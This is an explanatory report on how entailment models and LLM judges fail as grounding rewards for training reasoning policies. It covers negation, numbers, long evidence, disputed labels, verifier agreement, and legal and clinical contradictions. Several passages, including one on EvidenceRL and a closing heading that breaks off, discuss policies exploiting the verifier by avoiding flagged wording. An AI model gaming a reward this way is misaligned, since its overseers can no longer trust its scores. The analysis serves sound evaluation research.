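Negation in either the premise or the hypothesis can mislead an entailment model. Words such as "nobody" and "never" in a hypothesis are typical of contradictions. Of the 261 MultiNLI pairs that broke the shared-words rule, 133 had a negation in the premise but none in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can learn from such pairs to treat any unmatched "not" as a contradiction. It may then reject "The shop does not open on Mondays" when the snippet reads "The shop is closed on Mondays." This error matters because contradiction usually carries the heaviest penalty.

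There is little recent evidence on how often small classifiers make this mistake. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model with 14 million parameters to rely less on wording clues and reports that it still handled negation and numbers poorly. But the paper gives two different accuracies for its hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%, so its figures may be unreliable.

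Verifiers sometimes accept wrong numbers and sometimes reject acceptable ones. A verifier that relies on shared words may miss a change from "1987" to "1978" because the rest of the sentence stays the same. A strict verifier may reject a claim as false because it rounds a figure. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 judge did this frequently, and the researchers had to change its prompt.

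Using a separate program to compare the numbers isn't a complete solution. Hobbs and Hinson's *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a fact-checking system, sold by their company, that includes such a rule. On LLM-AggreFact's 29,320 test claims, the rule caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. Dates cause similar trouble. "Schmidt was chief executive from 2001 to 2011" entails that he held the post in 2005, but it doesn't contain the number 2005.

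### Long evidence and support in two places

Verifiers also do worse on longer evidence. One of the commercial models inside GauntletScore had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% on documents under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more. The mix of datasets differs between the two groups, so length may not explain the whole gap. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop on Japanese claims when the relevant content was in longer sources or in more than one source.

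Entailment models also make errors on long hypotheses. In one part of LLM-AggreFact, each claim is a whole summary of a news article, usually correct except for one detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. The same commercial model caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. The full GauntletScore system caught 33, largely because it checked the summaries one sentence at a time. This supports splitting a policy's output into steps before scoring it.

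Splitting the evidence is riskier, because facts that support a claim only together, such as Schmidt's and Page's terms at Google, may end up in separate pieces. When Godbole and Jia had Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B read long documents in pieces of about 500 tokens, it labeled claims as supported 6% less often. Among claims whose matching phrases were spread across pieces, over 10% of verdicts changed from supported to unsupported on eight of eleven datasets, while changes in the other direction stayed below 5%.

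A verifier may fail to combine facts even when it is given all the evidence at once. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck model with 12 general language models. MiniCheck trailed the best of them, OpenAI's o1, most clearly on two benchmarks that require several steps of reasoning. Training on synthetic multi-step examples narrowed the gap without harming results elsewhere. Without such training, a verifier used as a reward will tend to score sound inferences as neutral, even though these are among the steps a reasoning policy most needs to write.

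### Facts from the verifier's own training

A verifier may approve a step because its training data contained the same fact, rather than because the text it was given supports the step. This is a failure of grounding, even if the fact is true.

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested three language models by replacing premises with unrelated ones about the same people or things. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The models were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailed" when they had rated the hypothesis true on its own.

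Newer models have the same weakness. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, had verifiers label a claim and cite the sentences that justified the label. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds. A verifier that relies on the document should soon answer that there is not enough information.

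The table shows how much of its original accuracy each verifier retained on FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles. For a grounded verifier, this figure would be close to zero.

| Verifier | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56% | 32% |
| The same Llama model after ordinary fine-tuning | 89% | 89% |
| The same Llama model trained with deleted evidence | 1% | 0% |

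The first column somewhat overstates the problem, because other sentences in the document may support the claim. This is less likely after four deletions.

Ordinary fine-tuning made the weakness much worse, probably because the researchers had excluded claims labeled "not enough information" from the training data, so the model apparently never saw that verdict as a correct answer. To fix this, they added a second copy of each training example with the evidence removed and "not enough information" as the target. This barely lowered accuracy on FEVER. On climate claims with the evidence present, however, the new verifier's accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

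The unsupported job title that Roit and colleagues' classifier accepted was true, but false facts are a greater danger. A policy and a verifier trained on similar web text may have learned the same outdated fact, and the reward would then reinforce it.

### Labels that people dispute

A benchmark counts a verifier as wrong whenever it departs from the human label, but people often have good reasons to disagree about the label. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorts these reasons into ten categories. Some involve loosely related words, such as whether "technological advances" include advances in electronics. Others involve what a speaker implies. For example, "Some students came" suggests that not all of them came, but doesn't strictly rule out that they all did. In a third group, the premise makes the hypothesis likely but not certain.

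In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found disagreements of this kind in five popular datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, despite their reported high agreement. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports similar disagreements and links them to that finding. ChaosNLI, the dataset from *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), has 100 labels for each pair, enough to show how annotators' opinions are divided.

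Current benchmarks also contain unreliable labels. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking datasets and judged 9.1% ambiguous and another 6.7% mislabeled. One ambiguous claim about the "Red Devils" is supported only if the reader knows this is a nickname for Manchester United. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine verifiers. However, they had used language models to find the doubtful items, which may have favored verifiers that reason like those models.

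When people disagree about a step's label, the penalty depends on how the reward treats that disagreement. Self-Correcting RAG's weights are −2 for contradiction and −0.2 for neutral. If 60 of 100 annotators call a step contradicted and 40 call it neutral, using only the majority label gives a score of −2, while averaging the weights by the annotators' shares gives $0.6\times(-2)+0.4\times(-0.2)=-1.28$. A classifier's probabilities can replace those shares only if they match them, and a classifier trained on one label per pair has little opportunity to learn how opinion divides. A cautious alternative is to apply the full penalty only above a high contradiction probability and to treat less certain cases as neutral.

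### What agreement between verifiers hides

Two verifiers can usually agree without the cheaper one being a good substitute for the other. While developing VERITAS, Zhichao Xu and colleagues compared a large entailment model based on T5-XXL with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on whether a search agent's query followed from its preceding thought. For the agent Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the two gave the same verdict 94.7% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.058.

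Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each verifier kept its own share of acceptances but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The made-up table below shows how agreement can be high while kappa stays near zero. Each verifier accepts 950 of 1,000 pairs.

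| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model accepts | 905 | 45 |
| Entailment model rejects | 45 | 5 |

The two verifiers each reject 50 of the 1,000 pairs, but have only five rejections in common. They agree on 91% of the pairs, but chance alone would give $0.95^2+0.05^2=90.5\%$ agreement, so kappa is about 0.05. A reward that penalizes rejected steps would therefore penalize mostly different steps depending on which verifier it used.

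The reported kappa of 0.058 is doubtful. The entailment model accepted 95.1% of the pairs and Claude accepted 93.5%, so their 94.7% agreement implies a kappa of about 0.5. *AgentLTL* (2026) reports figures that are consistent with one another and show the same effect of high agreement with a low kappa. An automatic grounding check and a language model judge agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 agent runs, with a kappa of 0.09. The check accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4%, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 75%.

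Zhichao Xu and colleagues found a clearer fault in the entailment model when they tested whether the final answer followed from the last thought. On Natural Questions, the answer's words appeared in Search-R1's last thought 80.8% of the time, but the entailment model accepted only 58.3% of the thought-answer pairs. On HotpotQA, the figures were 77.4% and 46.1%. The team read examples and found that the model often rejected coherent pairs, probably because the answers were short phrases rather than full statements. Used as a reward, the model would discourage short answers.

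Verifiers with nearly equal benchmark scores can flag different claims. In Godbole and Jia's study, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had an average balanced accuracy of 77.4% and GPT-4 Turbo had 76.2%. Yet on five of 14 datasets, the two models overlapped on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

### How many penalties are deserved

Most reasoning steps don't contradict the evidence, so even a small rate of false alarms can produce more penalties than the real contradictions do. Suppose 3% of steps are contradictions, and the verifier catches 80% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 steps, the expected numbers are:

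| | Penalized | Not penalized |
|---|---|---|
| 30 contradictions | 24 | 6 |
| 970 other steps | 48.5 | 921.5 |

Of the 72.5 penalties, 24 (33%) fall on real contradictions. Catching every contradiction would raise this share to 38%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 71%. If training reduces contradictions to 1% of steps and the verifier stays the same, the share falls to 14%.

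The reward can still push the policy in the right direction, because a contradiction is 16 times as likely to be penalized as any other step. False alarms are a greater risk when they cluster on one kind of sentence. Suppose sentences with a negation make up a tenth of the non-contradictory steps but receive half of the false alarms. The verifier would then penalize 25% of those sentences, enough to teach the policy to avoid them.

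In RAGTruth, the largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact, about 8% of claims are unsupported. GauntletScore rejected 90.8% of these but also 15.1% of the supported claims, so only about 34% of its rejections were correct. One of its component models, used alone, rejected fewer of the unsupported claims (78.9%) but only 7.3% of the supported ones, so about 48% of its rejections were correct. GauntletScore still had the higher balanced accuracy (87.8% against 85.8%) because that measure gives the two groups equal weight, however rare unsupported claims are.

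Requiring two verifiers to agree before applying a penalty can reduce undeserved penalties. In the example above, two verifiers with independent errors would raise the share of penalties that are deserved to about 89%, but they would catch 64% of the contradictions instead of 80%. Real verifiers share many errors, so the gain would be smaller. GauntletScore counts a contradiction only if two of its models agree.

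### Where general-purpose verifiers stand

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was the best model on LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* when the leaderboard opened. By November 15, 2026, the 27-billion-parameter nimble-v4-max had the top published average, 79.5%, about two points above the score that Godbole and Jia gave for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. A nine-billion-parameter version of nimble scored 77.8%. The top five were all decision models, which were introduced in 2026 and answer a closed question with a probability, without writing text. GauntletScore also averaged 79.5%, but its 95% confidence interval is about two points wide, so the order of the leading systems means little.

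Decision models and frontier language models differ more in the errors they make than in their overall scores. Hobbs and Hinson compared both kinds on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Second decision model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
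| GauntletScore, which combines all three | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found the same pattern on 495 claims. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 73.8% and the decision model Jev had 73.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 14.1%.

Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims and Jev about five cents. At 80 checks per question, one pass through FSPO's 2,000 questions with evidence would cost about $1,400 with Astra and $8 with Jev. In another test, Do Rosario and Atef sent only Jev's uncertain claims to Astra. This kept the accuracy and cost about a third as much as using Astra for every claim. Sending the same share of claims, chosen at random, worked just as well, so Jev's confidence was little help in finding its mistakes.

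Seo and colleagues found in 2025 that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of 12 language models, and that o1 with examples was the best verifier they tested. A language model prompted with instructions alone may therefore look like a weaker verifier than it is.

Progress has been uneven across types of text. The leading single models score 87% to 91% on RAGTruth, but only 59% to 61% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, where guessing would give 50%. On whole news summaries, the six systems with the highest averages score 64% to 68%. GauntletScore's sentence-by-sentence checking raised this to 76%, but it still rejected too many supported claims that were paraphrased, and accepted only 71% of the supported claims in WiCE, a dataset built from Wikipedia.

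LLM-AggreFact counts both contradictions and claims that the evidence doesn't mention as unsupported, so none of these scores measures how well a verifier tells the two apart. A reward that penalizes contradictions ten times as heavily as neutral steps depends on that distinction. A developer therefore needs to test it separately, on steps that people have labeled as entailed, neutral or contradictory.

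## Contradictions missed in law and medicine

Xu and colleagues list their reward's reliance on off-the-shelf entailment models as a limitation of Self-Correcting RAG. They write that such models, including RoBERTa-large-mnli, generally work on standard subjects but may miss subtle contradictions in law or medicine without domain fine-tuning. They did not measure this problem, and their six test sets contain general questions about people, places and events, with no contracts or patient records. The same classifier also counted the contradictions in their results, so any it missed would have made the system look better.

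Other studies clearly show that general entailment models do worse on legal and clinical text than on everyday text. They give less evidence on whether the models miss contradictions in particular, because some tests contain few contradictions and others count them together with unsupported claims. The proposed remedy of fine-tuning is also uncertain, because models fine-tuned on contracts or trial reports still miss many contradictions.

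### Contradictions between clauses

In a contract, the wording that settles a question is often far from the wording that raises it. The evidence contradicts the reasoning step in each of these made-up pairs.

| Evidence | Reasoning step | What settles the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Recipient shall not disclose the Information, except to its employees." | "Recipient shall not disclose the Information to its employees." | The exception reverses the rule |
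| "Recipient may disclose the Information only to its Representatives." Ten pages earlier: "'Representatives' means directors and employees." | "Recipient may show the Information to its outside lawyers." | The definition |
| "Supplier shall replace defective goods." | "Supplier may choose whether to replace defective goods." | "Shall" creates a duty, "may" a choice |
| "Buyer must report defects within 30 days of delivery." | "The goods arrived on March 1, so the report of April 5 was in time." | April 5 is 35 days after March 1 |

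The false step about employees uses only words from the evidence, in nearly the same order, so a verifier that relies on shared words will probably accept it. The step about outside lawyers is neutral unless the program gives the verifier the rule and the definition together.

Differences in jurisdiction tend to cause false alarms rather than missed contradictions. English law allows six years to sue on an ordinary contract, while California law allows four on a written one. A reasoning step that correctly gives four years for California will seem to contradict a passage on English law unless both texts name their jurisdiction.

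Superseded rules cause the same problem as the outdated museum guide. If an amendment extends a notice period from 30 to 60 days, the original clause still entails "30 days", so the model being trained earns full credit for that answer unless the program removes the old clause before scoring.

### What ContractNLI measured

*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) is the best-known test of entailment in contracts. It pairs each of 607 non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 hypotheses, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." Annotators marked each hypothesis as entailed, contradicted or not mentioned. The agreements average about 2,250 tokens, and 86% are longer than the 512 tokens BERT can process at once.

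The team's system reads an agreement in overlapping pieces and gives more weight to those that seem to contain evidence. With BERT-large, it labeled 87.5% of the pairs correctly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases it found with the share of its reported cases that were correct, was 0.83 for entailment but only 0.36 for contradiction. Koreeda and Manning attribute the gap to imbalanced labels in the data. The way the scores are averaged may also contribute, since only about half of the hypotheses have both entailed and contradicted examples.

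Some errors came from selecting the wrong sentences as evidence. In a simpler test with only two labels, entailment and contradiction, the system's F1 for contradiction was 0.49, while a BERT-large classifier given the right sentences by annotators reached 0.62. Better evidence selection would help, but many contradictions would still be missed.

The system had particular difficulty with exceptions. For each hypothesis, one of the two labels is more common, and the system did well on pairs with that label whether or not there was an exception. On pairs with the rarer label, its accuracy was 77% without an exception and 40% with an exception in the same sentence or list item. When the exception was elsewhere in the agreement, the system got none of these pairs right, compared with 72% when there was no such exception. It had apparently learned the usual label for each hypothesis and gave it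 even when an exception reversed the answer.

These percentages come from very few cases. The analysis used 61 agreements, and the published shares imply that, among pairs with the rarer label, at most nine had a nearby exception and about four had a distant one. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is uncertain.

Koreeda and Manning had also expected references to definitions to cause errors, but concluded that they did not. However, every pair with such a reference had the common label, so a system that ignored the definition and always gave that label would have scored just as well.

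In another experiment, which matters more for a reward, they replaced the text of each hypothesis with an arbitrary symbol, so the system had to learn what each symbol stood for from training examples alone. Accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 84.9%. The system had therefore mostly learned to answer 17 familiar questions about one type of agreement, and much less to compare an unfamiliar sentence with a clause. A policy constantly writes new sentences, so a verifier trained this way would probably do worse on reasoning steps than its test score suggests. The system's errors on exceptions persisted even though it had been fine-tuned on 423 agreements of the same type.

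### Recent legal tests

*Privacy Washing* (2026), which looks for contradictions within privacy policies, cites a score of 66.34% for a DeBERTa-large classifier on the statute-law task of COLIEE 2023, an annual competition in legal text processing. The classifier was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, without legal training. Such classifiers score above 90% on general benchmarks. The real gap is wider than these scores suggest, because guessing would give about 50% on the COLIEE task, which has only two answers, but 33% on a task with three labels. The COLIEE score does not show how many of the errors were missed contradictions. *Privacy Washing* recommends using entailment models for a first screening and several other models to check what they flag.

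*LegalBench* (2023), a widely used collection of legal tasks, can't be used to measure missed contradictions either. It includes short excerpts from ContractNLI but gives contradictory and unrelated excerpts the same label, "unsupportive".

In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to insert about 24,000 flaws into contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. Some flaws make parts of a contract conflict with each other, and others make it conflict with outside law. Both groups include ambiguous wording, missing clauses, misused terms, broken structure and direct inconsistencies. Three researchers in language processing accepted 98.6% of a sample of the flaws as meaningful contradictions. A legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic, but lawyers did not check the individual flaws.

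In the simplest task, a language model had to say whether a contract contained any discrepancy. The table covers direct inconsistencies within contracts from CUAD, a collection of commercial agreements. The false-alarm column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which imply that about half of the contracts were unaltered.

| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Unaltered contracts flagged | Accuracy |
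|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | about 95% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.5% | about 73% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8% | about 88% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.7% | about 83% | 34.5% |

Roy Choudhury and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Flash first because its F1 score was about 63% on these contracts, but a program that always answered "yes" would have scored about 67%. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed few contradictions only because it flagged nearly everything. Used as a reward, it would have penalized sound and faulty contracts alike.

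Three of the four models did worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with the test as well as with the models. Real contracts contain flaws, so the models may have been right to flag some of the unaltered ones. The models are also no longer current, and judging a whole contract is harder than comparing one step with one clause.

When the flaw conflicted with outside law, the models had to name that law. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a matching citation less than 14% of the time. Two judge models rated the explanations about four out of five for clarity but no higher than 2.6 for completeness.

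A better entailment model cannot by itself detect contradictions that depend on a missing clause. The paper cites a dispute between a builder and a casino. Their contract had no waiver of consequential damages, which are losses such as profits missed because of a delay, and the builder became liable for $14.5 million, over twenty times its fee. Suppose a policy had read that contract and written, "The builder is not liable for lost profits." No sentence in the contract contradicts this, but it conflicts with the law that applies when a contract has no such waiver. The verifier can detect the conflict only if the program retrieves that law.

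### Contradictions in clinical notes

Clinical notes often give a number, an abbreviation or a test result and leave its meaning to the reader. Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, had four clinicians read sentences from patients' medical histories and write hypotheses that were true, possibly true or false of the patient. The resulting dataset, MedNLI, has 14,049 pairs. These are some of the pairs that most of their models got wrong:

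| Sentence from the note | Hypothesis | Correct verdict | Models' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "WBC 12, Hct 41." | "WBC slightly elevated" | entailment | contradiction |
| "No CP or fevers." | "Patient has no angina" | entailment | neutral |
| "Head CT was negative for bleed." | "The patient has intracranial hemorrhage" | contradiction | neutral |
| "EKG showed T-wave depression in V3-5" | "Patient has a normal EKG" | contradiction | neutral |
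| "The infant emerged with spontaneous cry." | "The infant was still born." | contradiction | entailment |

WBC stands for white blood cell count, and 12 (in thousands per microliter) is just above the usual upper limit of about 11. Judging the first pair requires knowing both the abbreviation and the limit. CP stands for chest pain, of which angina is one kind. In a reward with Self-Correcting RAG's weights, a confident neutral verdict on the missed hemorrhage would spare the policy nine-tenths of the penalty.

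A verifier can easily misread doses because a small change in the text can make a large difference. "100 mg" differs from "100 mcg" by one letter but is a thousand times as large, while "0.1 mg" and "100 mcg" are the same dose. A verifier can also misread statements of uncertainty. "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" neither supports nor contradicts "The patient has pneumonia", but a verifier that reacts to the negation may label the pair a contradiction.

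Some findings are true only at one time or for one group. Kidney function may be poor on admission and normal a week later, so "The patient has normal kidney function" can agree with one note and contradict another. A trial that found fewer relapses in patients under 65 doesn't show whether the drug helps a patient of 80. If a model cites the trial to conclude that the drug will help that patient, the correct label is neutral, but a verifier may well accept the step because the drug, the disease and the benefit all match.

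Romanov and Shivade's neural models scored 70% to 74% on MedNLI after training on it. When trained only on general text, the same models scored 21 to 29 points lower, between about 44% and 52%, compared with 33% for guessing.

Lack of medical knowledge may not explain the whole drop. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses reached an F1 of 61.9 on MedNLI, so many of the answers could be guessed from the clinicians' wording. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) examines these clues, which a model can learn by training on MedNLI but not by training on photo captions. Romanov and Shivade also found that most errors confused entailment with neutral, which is some evidence against the idea that contradictions are the main weakness.

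### Altered statements about clinical trials

The clinical-trial contests come closer to testing for missed contradictions. Their dataset, NLI4CT, has 2,400 expert-labeled statements about 1,000 breast cancer trials. Each statement concerns one trial report or compares two, and a system has to decide whether the evidence entails or contradicts it, with no neutral label. The best system in the 2023 contest had an F1 of 0.856.

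For the next contest, *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) added 5,000 altered versions of the 500 test statements. One original statement gives the length of a treatment as 14 days. Changing this to "2 weeks" keeps the meaning, while changing it to "3 hours" makes the statement contradict the report. Other alterations rephrase the statement, reverse its meaning or attach an irrelevant medical definition.

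The organizers then measured how often a system changed its answer when the correct answer changed, counting only statements it had originally got right. They also measured how often it kept its answer when the meaning stayed the same. The table gives averages for four kinds of model.

| Model (number of systems) | F1 on original statements | Changed its answer when it should | Kept its answer when it should |
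|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2) | 0.77 | 91% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B (4) | 0.75 | 84% | 69% |
| DeBERTa (5) | 0.76 | 76% | 75% |
| RoBERTa entailment models (1) | 0.57 | 64% | 56% |

GPT-4 and DeBERTa have nearly the same F1, but DeBERTa missed about a quarter of the relevant changes and GPT-4 missed less than a tenth. Most of these changes turned an entailed statement into a contradicted one, so the missed changes were largely contradictions. The entry most like Self-Correcting RAG's classifier, an ensemble of RoBERTa entailment models, missed over a third despite being fine-tuned. One entry is too little evidence to reject the architecture, but the result fits Xu and colleagues' warning better than anything in their own paper.

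The four kinds of model also changed their answers on 24% to 44% of the statements that had been reworded without a change in meaning. A reward that varies this much with wording would sometimes penalize a correct step and give credit for the same claim in other words.

Jullien and colleagues do not break the results down by type of alteration. Only 276 of the altered statements contain a numerical contradiction, so the averages mostly reflect changes in wording and provide little evidence about performance on doses or laboratory values.

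### EvidenceRL in medicine and law

In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models with an entailment reward in both fields. Their medical verifier, PubMedBERT-MNLI-MedNLI, was pretrained on biomedical articles and then fine-tuned on MultiNLI and MedNLI. They found no public entailment model for law, so they used nli-deberta-v3-large, which was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. This is the kind of general verifier that Xu and colleagues warn against.

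In the medical task, a policy read an intensive-care record and named five heart diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a paragraph of reasoning for each. The team removed the parts of the record that stated the diagnosis. They trained on 3,700 cases and tested on 1,000. In the legal task, the policy answered multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam, after training on 954 of them.

A full patient record is too long for the verifier, and the sentence that matters may get lost among the others. The team's answer, which they call focus-then-verify, is to build several shorter premises. Each combines the patient's main complaint and recent history with one other part of the record, such as the physical exam, or with one retrieved passage. For each premise $p$ and piece of reasoning $r$, the program computes

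$$\Delta(p,r)=P_{\text{ent}}(p,r)-P_{\text{con}}(p,r)$$

and keeps the value furthest from zero, with its sign, as the grounding score $g$.

This avoids the main fault of Self-Correcting RAG's printed formula. With the probabilities used earlier, a contradicting passage scores $0.02-0.95=-0.93$ and an irrelevant one $0.02-0.03=-0.01$. The program keeps −0.93, so the irrelevant passage can't cancel the penalty. Conflicting sources remain a problem. If one passage scores +0.93 and another −0.93, a change of 0.01 in either score determines whether the policy gets nearly the highest or nearly the lowest grounding score.

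The full reward adds a point for correct formatting and up to a point for correct answers:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{answer}}+(1+g).$$

Moving from neutral to fully supported reasoning raises $g$ from 0 to 1, which adds as much reward as correcting a wrong answer. VERITAS, by comparison, gave faithful reasoning a weight of at most 0.05.

Tamo and colleagues describe the scoring as sentence-level, but according to their appendix, only the legal reward splits the reasoning into sentences. The medical reward scores each paragraph as a whole. The legal program also shortens any passage over the verifier's 512-token limit, which could remove an exception near the end.

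Long premises may be a poor choice for finding contradictions. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) compared the use of whole documents and single sentences on SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with research abstracts. It measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right evidence always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. Using sentences instead of documents raised this score from 0.156 to 0.750 for contradicting evidence but lowered it from 0.915 to 0.810 for supporting evidence. A developer could therefore look for support in longer passages and for contradictions in single sentences.

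### What EvidenceRL improved

The table compares models before and after training. In medicine, the answer score is an F1 for the three most likely diagnoses, with a language model deciding whether each matches the record. In law, it is the percentage of correct answers. The grounding score runs from −100 to 100.

| Policy and field | Answer score | Grounding score | Answers both correct and supported |
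|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medicine | 37.0 → 54.5 | 47.6 → 78.7 | 31.8% → 61.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 38.2 → 53.9 | 21.3 → 61.1 | 27.4% → 55.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B, medicine | 46.5 → 49.3 | 23.5 → 40.5 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 57.3 → 60.7 | 3.3 → 51.9 | 18.8% → 41.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, law | 60.7 → 60.7 | 21.0 → 33.6 | 22.2% → 37.6% |

The abstract gives the first model's final grounding score as 78.2 instead of 78.7. That model also improved the most, and the Gemma models improved much less.

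In each field, one grounding model scored every method. Tamo and colleagues argue that any bias in it would therefore affect all methods equally. But the EvidenceRL policies were trained to score well on this same model, so they are the most likely to benefit from its weaknesses.

The answer scores don't depend on the verifier, and they show a real improvement in medicine, though most of it came from the reward for correct answers. Three policies trained without the grounding reward had diagnostic F1 scores of 57.5, 49.7 and 54.2. Adding the grounding reward raised the grounding scores considerably but lowered F1 by three to five points, to 54.5, 46.8 and 49.3.

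The team rescored the medical answers with a general DeBERTa model to test whether the policies had merely adapted to the training verifier. Across five policies, the share of diagnoses both correct and supported rose by 1 to 16 points under DeBERTa, compared with 5 to 30 under the training verifier. Even these smaller gains don't all reflect better use of evidence, because the share also rises when a policy simply gets more diagnoses right.

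The difference was larger for contradictions. Under the training verifier, the share of wrong diagnoses with contradicted reasoning fell by 1.5 to 13.4 points. Under DeBERTa, it fell by 0.3 to 1.8 points. Tamo and colleagues suggest that DeBERTa is less sensitive because it lacks biomedical training. That may be right, since a verifier that detects few contradictions can't show much of a decline. The policies may also have learned to avoid wording that the training verifier flags as contradictory. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, so clinicians would have to read a sample of the answers.

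The legal results are weaker evidence because the test was small. The paper reports 173 test questions, but its percentages and margins of error fit 117. With 117 questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from 67 correct answers to 71, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of answers both correct and supported rose from 22 to 48, an increase far too large to be due to chance, but that count comes from the verifier used in training. The general DeBERTa model can't serve as an independent check here, because a model of that kind was already the legal verifier.

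One patient's case suggests that biomedical training doesn't make a verifier reliable. The record included high troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), an abnormal stress test, and clots in the heart. A model fine-tuned on example answers diagnosed a type of heart attack and cited all three findings. The recorded diagnoses included a heart attack, yet the verifier scored the reasoning −0.35. The EvidenceRL policy cited the same troponin level and stress test and scored +0.93. The paper prints only part of each paragraph, so the omitted text may explain the low score, but nothing in the printed part contradicts the record.

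### Vocabulary, knowledge or inference

A verifier can miss a contradiction in a specialized field for several reasons, and fine-tuning isn't the best fix for all of them. Suppose the verifier returns neutral for the note "WBC 12" and the false step "The white cell count is normal". A developer can find out why by adding information to the premise one piece at a time.

Writing out "White blood cell count: 12,000 per microliter" tests whether the problem is vocabulary. If the verdict changes to contradiction, the abbreviation caused the error. Adding "The normal range is 4,000 to 11,000" tests whether the problem is missing background knowledge. If the verdict is still neutral, the verifier is failing to compare two numbers.

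The remedy depends on why the entailment model missed the contradiction. For unfamiliar vocabulary, a program can expand abbreviations and insert a contract's definitions before scoring, and training on text from the field can teach common terms. Missing knowledge, such as a reference range or the current statute, is better supplied as an extra premise, because people can then check and update the source. For failures of inference, a calculator can compare numbers and dates, but exceptions and conditions need a more capable verifier or training pairs in which the exception changes the verdict.

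Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tried to separate knowledge from inference with pairs of questions. In one pair, the main task describes a patient with severe kidney disease who receives 1,000 mg of the diabetes drug metformin twice a day, followed by a statement predicting several benefits, including protection of the kidneys. The knowledge question asks whether this dose is dangerous for such a patient. Six language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 91.8% on the knowledge questions but 25% on the main tasks. They averaged 4% on main tasks that, like this one, combined drug, dose, schedule and patient.

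The gap suggests that giving these models more facts would help little, but part of the gap probably comes from the labels. The study defines a contradiction as a pair of statements that can't both be true. But it also labels a pair as a contradiction when a report gives results without a comparison group and the statement says the treatment worked. Both could be true, so by the study's own definition the correct label is neutral, and a careful verifier would lose points for choosing it. Each of the four kinds of task has only ten examples, so even a few disputed labels matter a good deal.

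*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) gives clearer evidence of an inference problem. It tested 17 language models on 1,624 questions about patient measurements. Most models found the requested value over 85% of the time, but some scored below 15% when they had to compare or combine values. A verifier with this weakness could find an abnormal white cell count in a note and still accept the claim that it is normal.

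Fine-tuning on medical data sometimes made this worse, lowering numerical skill by more than 30%. The tests were on language models, and the effect on a small entailment classifier may differ. But a developer who fine-tunes a verifier to teach it clinical vocabulary should test its handling of numbers before and after.

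## How models in training exploit the reward, and how to notice

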